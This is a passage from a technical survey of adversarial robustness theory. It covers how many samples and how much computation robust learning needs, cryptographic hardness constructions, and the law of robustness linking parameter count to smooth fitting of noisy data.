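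### Why the two definitions disagree

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that almost no concept class is robustly learnable under every distribution, while Montasser and colleagues proved that every class with a finite VC dimension is. The theorems are compatible because they use different definitions of the learner's task. The table compares these definitions on three problems.

| Problem | Exact-in-the-ball risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk |
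|---|---|---|
| Target is x₁ or x₂, which are always equal; one flip | No learner can guarantee less than 1/2 | No classifier can have less than 1/2 |
| AND of 20 bits, uniform inputs, ten flips | Low risk takes hundreds of thousands of examples | "Always 0" has a risk of one in a million, with no data |
| Parity of some bits, uniform inputs, any budget of at least one flip | Slightly more than n examples usually give zero risk | No classifier can have less than 1/2 |

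An email that contains both "free" and "winner" can become one that contains only "winner", and so can an email that contains neither. A classifier can give that altered email only one label, so if the two originals have different correct labels, it must fail on one of them under the constant-in-the-ball definition. Neither more data nor knowing the target function would prevent this.

In the second problem, the target's own constant-in-the-ball risk is about 59%, because ten flips often change the true label. Under this definition, a classifier can lower its risk by ignoring those changes, which makes the task trivial. Parity shows the opposite pattern. Random examples give the learner linear equations that identify the target, but the target itself has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1.

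Montasser and colleagues' theorem for the realizable case assumes that some function in the class has zero constant-in-the-ball risk, which requires inputs with different labels to be more than 2ρ flips apart. None of these three problems satisfies that assumption. Without it, the learner only has to do about as well as the best function in the class. In the first problem, every single-bit function has a risk of 1, so any output meets this requirement.

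The exact-in-the-ball definition requires the learner to predict the true label even on strings that may never appear in its data. Most of the negative results come from this requirement.

### Easy data that become hard under attack

The 2026 theorems concern the worst distribution for each class. For a particular distribution, robustness can still require much more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for inputs with d real values, using the constant-in-the-ball definition. The label y is 1 or −1, and an input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise on each value, with standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size.

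One example is enough for ordinary learning. Given an example x with label y, the learner sets w = yx and classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. The signal in the d values adds up to about d, while most of the noise cancels, so the error is at most 1%.

An attacker who can change each value by ε can lower the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). With a single example, w consists mostly of noise of size σ, so the score can fall by about εσd. That is more than d if ε is larger than 1/σ. Averaging m examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√m, and the fall is then smaller than d once

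m > ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better, even with a nonlinear classifier. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the robust error is close to 1/2. For a fixed ε, the gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust learning grows roughly as √d, which is about 55 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

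The 2026 results are compatible with this gap. Linear classifiers of this kind have a VC dimension of d, so even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to d in the worst case. On Schmidt's distribution, ordinary learning needs only one example, and robust learning needs more, but still far fewer than the worst case requires.

Schmidt and colleagues also studied data on a cube whose bits are −1 and 1. Each class has a typical string, and every bit of an input matches it with a probability slightly above 1/2. Again, one example is enough for ordinary learning, but a robust linear classifier needs many more. The attacker can make small real-valued changes to every bit but can't flip any, so a classifier that first rounds each value back to −1 or 1 removes the attack and needs no extra data. MNIST pixels are mostly near black or white, so a similar step can be used there. Adding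 rounding to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed and gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1.

A weaker robustness goal can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a class of functions for which resisting every change in the ball takes more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting all but a small share of them takes no more. The weaker goal would be enough against random noise, but it offers much less protection against an attacker, who looks for the rare changes on which the classifier is allowed to fail.

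### How much this explains about photographs

Lack of data does not explain why ordinary image networks are so fragile. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, yet Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network by changing each pixel value by at most one step out of 255. The theorems in this section are about how much data a learner needs when it is trained to be robust, and ordinary networks are not trained that way.

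The amount of training data matters much more when training includes attacks. Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. Schmidt's account would predict the later gains from millions of generated images. Bartoldson's fitted formula suggests that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited images.

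The exponential lower bound for conjunctions is a poor model of this shortage. It depends on an attacker who can change the true label of a large share of inputs in a way the training data almost never show, and few photographs change their true label at the usual budgets. MNIST at a budget of 0.3 is closer to the conjunction problem, because about a fifth of the digits that Tramèr's team tested could be changed into a different digit within that budget.

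The bounds based on VC dimension apply to photographs in principle but are far too loose to predict anything. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 60V/m is below 1 only if V is at most 833, but networks with millions of parameters typically have VC dimensions in the millions or more. The voting algorithm may be more useful than the bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among networks adversarially trained on random halves of the data would narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Researchers could test this on CIFAR-10 without new images.

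## The computation and model size that robustness may need

The bounds on sample size place no limit on the learner's computation. Even when a robust classifier exists and the examples are enough to identify it, finding it could take impractically long. The network might also have too few parameters to represent it.

### Tasks that are hard only under attack

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, built a task that is easy to learn non-robustly but that no statistical-query algorithm can feasibly learn robustly. Such an algorithm gets information about the data only by submitting a function of an input and its label and receiving the function's average over the distribution, with a small error. Gradient descent fits this description because the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples, but nearest-neighbour classification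 doesn't, because it uses individual examples.

The construction starts with two distributions on a line, A and B. The first m moments of each (mean, variance and so on) match those of a standard bell curve. But nearly all of A's probability lies close to a few points, and nearly all of B's lies close to points in the gaps between them, like the teeth of two interleaved combs. The inputs have d dimensions, with k directions hidden from the learner. An input's position along each hidden direction is drawn from A if the input belongs to one class and from B if it belongs to the other. Its positions along the remaining directions are drawn from the bell curve.

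A classifier given the hidden directions can check which comb most of the k positions fit. To fool it, an attacker has to shift many of them by about 1/√m each, for a total ℓ2 distance of about √(k/m). A learner without the directions gets almost the same averages as it would from a Gaussian, unless a query happens to line up with them. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular sets of directions, and each query can test only a tiny share of them. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d would be enough to learn such a classifier.

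So far, even ordinary learning is hard. The last step adds one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can then predict the label from this coordinate alone, but an attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference in that coordinate, so the learner again has to find the hidden directions.

### Versions based on cryptography

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. In their classification task, one class consists of random strings and the other of the generator's outputs.

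Suppose seeds have 500 bits and outputs have 1,000. Fewer than one in a billion random strings is within 100 bit flips of an output. A classifier with unlimited time could therefore withstand 50 flips by checking whether a string is within 50 flips of an output, but an efficient learner can only guess. As before, adding a label bit makes ordinary learning easy.

The generator they used has a secret key, the factors of a large number, that lets an efficient program recognise its outputs. But Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that the key works only on exact outputs. If an attack has flipped some bits, the classifier must try undoing every possible combination of flips, which is efficient only if the number of flips stays constant as the strings get longer.

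They repaired this with an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some flips. Let F be a function with a secret key, whose output bit no efficient program can predict without that key. The inputs in the two classes are

class 0: (0, Encode(x, F(x)))

class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x))).

The first bit gives the label until an attacker changes it. A robust classifier has to decode the rest and compare the decoded bit with F(x). This is easy with the key, even after an attacker flips an eighth of the bits, but a learner without the key would have to predict F on a new x. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

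Degwekar and colleagues also built a task with no separate label bit. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can work out the code from clean examples by solving linear equations, and can then generate new examples of either class. If an attacker flips random bits, classifying the altered examples requires decoding a random code, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without a secret key.

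### A reduction from any class that is hard to learn

Gourdeau and colleagues found a simpler proof that needs no particular cryptographic tool. It starts with any class of functions on n bits that no efficient algorithm can learn, even without an attacker. To protect an input against k flips, write each of its bits 2k + 1 times and put the label at the end. With k = 1, the string 101 with label 1 becomes

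111 000 111 1.

Ordinary learning is now trivial, because the classifier can copy the last bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can change that bit but not the majority in any block, so a classifier can still recover the original string by taking majority votes.

If an efficient algorithm could robustly learn this new task, anyone could use it to learn the original class. They would encode the original training examples, run the algorithm on them, and classify each new string by encoding it with a 0 in place of its unknown label. That encoding differs from the correct one in at most one bit, so a robust classifier would usually give the right answer. Since no efficient algorithm can learn the original class, none can robustly learn the new task.

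The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, so it is not the obstacle. The true label is the same throughout each ball, so the proof works for both exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau and colleagues show that if the original class is hard even for a learner that can ask for the label of any string, the robust task is also hard for such a learner.

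The proof mostly transfers an existing difficulty from ordinary learning to robust learning, since ordinary learning would be just as hard without the label bit. The bit is an extreme version of the fragile features in Tsipras's model, because it predicts the label perfectly and flipping it reverses the prediction.

### Whether photographs are hard in this way

In all these constructions, an efficient learner does little or no better than guessing under attack. The best CIFAR-10 network does far better, so classifying photographs robustly is not hard in this extreme sense. Reaching human performance could still be computationally hard. In the statistical-query paper, Bubeck and colleagues call a proof of hardness for natural distributions the most important open question, and note that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

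Degwekar and colleagues suspect that researchers just haven't found the right algorithm for learning robust image classifiers. Their argument supposes that robust classifiers for some task exist but are hard to learn, and that one efficient attack defeats every efficient learner. Applying that attack to examples of both classes would then produce two distributions that are very different, because a robust classifier can separate them, but that no efficient program can distinguish. Cryptographers can build one-way functions from any such pair, and Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification provided one.

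I find this argument persuasive against the strongest kind of hardness, but it doesn't cover tasks where each learner needs its own attack. It also counts any polynomial running time as efficient, so it can't rule out a computation as large as the 10^30 operations in Bartoldson's forecast.

Training can also miss a robust classifier that isn't hard to find. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies clustered data similar to the data on which gradient flow finds fragile networks. With only two labels, gradient descent produces a network with almost perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs and almost none under attack. When each cluster has its own label, the network learns separate features for the clusters and becomes more robust. The labels and the training method caused the difficulty, and more computing time would not have removed it.

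### When hardness stops the attacker

An attacker has limited computing time too. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used this limit to protect a classifier that has adversarial examples. They give each input x a digital signature, a short string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce efficiently. The classifier rejects an input whose signature doesn't match, and otherwise classifies x as before. An attacker who changes x needs a new signature. An attacker with unlimited time can find one by trying every string, but an efficient attacker cannot.

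The classifier needs a public key to check signatures, but ordinary training examples don't include one, so Garg's team attach a fresh public key to every input. An error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that replacing it with the attacker's own key would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. The team also give a task in which the classifier must label every input. Efficient attackers almost never succeed on this task, while attackers with unlimited computation reduce the classifier to guessing between two labels.

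Garg and colleagues acknowledge showing only that such tasks exist. They also cite an efficient attack that changes a vanishing fraction of the input when its features are independent. Computational hardness therefore helps little on the uniform cube, where the geometric theorems apply.

A camera could sign each photograph, and the signature would expose later changes to the pixels. It would not protect against stickers on a stop sign, because the camera would sign the picture of the altered sign. The defences that Athalye's team broke had also made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them, and nobody had proved that finding them was infeasible.

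### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is its steepest slope anywhere:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs.

Suppose the sign of f gives the class. If f(x) = 1 and the Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is 5, then no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.2 can alter the predicted class at x. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that with several classes, the gap between the top two scores replaces f(x).

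The law concerns n examples with d values each, scaled so that inputs have length about 1, and a class of functions with p parameters of bounded size. The labels must contain noise. Its variance σ² is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction. If labels are 1 or −1 and a random 5% are wrong, σ² is 0.19, and a function with a lower error on the training set has usually fitted some of the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has

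Lip(f) ≥ constant × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. With p = n, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √d. Keeping it constant as d grows takes about nd parameters.

To see why, take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, and suppose the labels are random. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, here meaning that

Pr[|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²))

for every such function, where c is a constant that depends on the data. To fit the labels, f must equal 1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the rest. Its average is at least 1 away from one of these values. With d = 784, L = 5 and c = 1, a random input gives a value that far from the average with probability at most about three in ten million. For f to fit all n examples, this has to happen on about half of them, which has a probability of roughly e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

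The more functions a class contains, the more likely it is that one of them fits the data. If each of p parameters had 1,000 possible settings, the class would contain 1,000^p functions, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to p. Some function is therefore likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

The bound is nearly the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random examples are usually at least 1 apart, so a function with bounded slope can have a separate bump at each one, with the height set by its label. Storing the positions and heights takes n(d + 1) parameters. If most of a network's weights are zero, the law counts only the nonzero ones, but *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) notes that a 2024 refinement by Kumar, Luo and Sellke also counts the information that the choice of weights carries about the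 data.

### What the law predicts for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so

nd = 60,000 × 784 = 47,040,000.

Mądry's team needed far fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke report that robust accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. They suggest replacing 784 with an effective dimension, since digits fill only a small part of the space of images. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives 0.9 million to 9 million parameters, which is much closer to the experiments than the old rule of one parameter per example.

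They call this comparison highly speculative, and it is weak evidence because the range for the dimension is wide. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on test images in ℓ∞, while the law concerns training error and slopes in ℓ2.

Their estimate for ImageNet is even less certain. They suggested that good robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had between 100 million and 1 billion. This assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The contest's training set has 1.28 million images, and one study they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. Those figures give only about 51 million parameters, fewer than robust networks already had. (Bubeck and Sellke warn that such dimension estimates may be too low for their theorem, because a small curved surface can behave as if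 it had more dimensions.)

### Noise, data and the steepest slope

The law applies only to a function that fits noise. Without noise, a small class of functions might contain a smooth one that is always right. MNIST labels are rarely random, so Bubeck and Sellke treat the few percent of digits that good models get wrong as noise. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the function fits the noise, which is consistent with experiments in which robust test accuracy peaked early in training and then fell.

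Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry either. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for general bounded data, which leaves open the possibility that about n parameters are enough.

Peter studies data with heavier tails than a bell curve. The original rate still holds if the number of parameters, with logarithmic factors, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. With more parameters, the bound can fall to order n√d/p, and for some data it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, smooth fitting might then take about n√d parameters, which for MNIST is 1.7 million instead of 47 million.

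The law can fail without a limit on parameter size, as Bubeck and Sellke showed with three-layer networks. For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without any limit on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear activations. A ReLU network's slope jumps where a unit switches on, but if the network has Lipschitz constant L, its slope cannot jump by more than 2L. Huge weights must therefore cancel out or make the function steep. With m hidden units and n examples, the lower bound on L is about √(n/m), so a smooth fit takes roughly one unit per example.

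A more basic objection is that the steepest slope may lie far from any input that matters. A function could be flat almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each mislabelled training example. Its Lipschitz constant would be huge, but an attacker starting from a new input would usually have to move a long way to reach a spike. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even when its average squared slope is exponentially small. The slope of a classifier's score can also mislead because it depends on the score's scale. Multiplying the score by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times steeper without changing any answer.

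von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid both problems by using the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite class of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which is roughly the number of parameters. If p is at least n and a classifier's training error is clearly below the best error that the class can achieve on new data, its average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With p = n this is 1/√d, the same scale as in the theorems about random networks. A large average distance again takes about nd parameters. This is closer to what an attacker faces, but it still requires isoperimetry and labels that no classifier in the class can always predict.

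Fitting the training set smoothly also does not guarantee resistance to attacks on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a function with Lipschitz constant L fits noisy labels perfectly, its worst-case squared loss within distance ρ of an input is at most (Lρ)² on the training set but at least σ², the noise variance, on new data. A smooth function that has memorised noise therefore does worse on new inputs. However, the paper's bound on L for general data is of order n^(1/d) for n training examples in d dimensions, which is only about 1.01 for MNIST's 784 pixels.

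### What larger robust models have shown

Larger networks have often been more robust in experiments, as one would expect from the law. But size is not enough, since Mądry's ordinary and robust networks were equally large. Bombari and colleagues found in 2023 that a simple type of model that trains only the last layer, on top of random features, is not robust at any size by their measure.

Bartoldson's team also trained a smaller network on more images, and it beat a larger one. If a network had to fit the noise in every image, it would need more parameters to train on more images. A network trained on many generated images doesn't have to memorise them, so the experiment doesn't contradict the law, but it shows that the law is a poor guide to how large a network should be.

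Resisting attacks only around the training examples can take fewer parameters than the law suggests. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) finds that the number needed depends on the ratio of the attacker's budget to the separation between differently labelled examples. When this ratio is small, robust fitting takes about as many parameters as ordinary fitting, where roughly √n are enough.

Robustness on new inputs can require a much larger network than robustness on the training examples. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, for n training examples in d dimensions, about nd parameters are enough for low robust training error, but low robust test error can require a number exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number is exponential in k instead. For k = 20, roughly the dimension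 that Salvatore's team measured for natural images of one class, 2^k is only about a million parameters, while 10^k is far more than any network has. The theorem doesn't determine which is closer for photographs.
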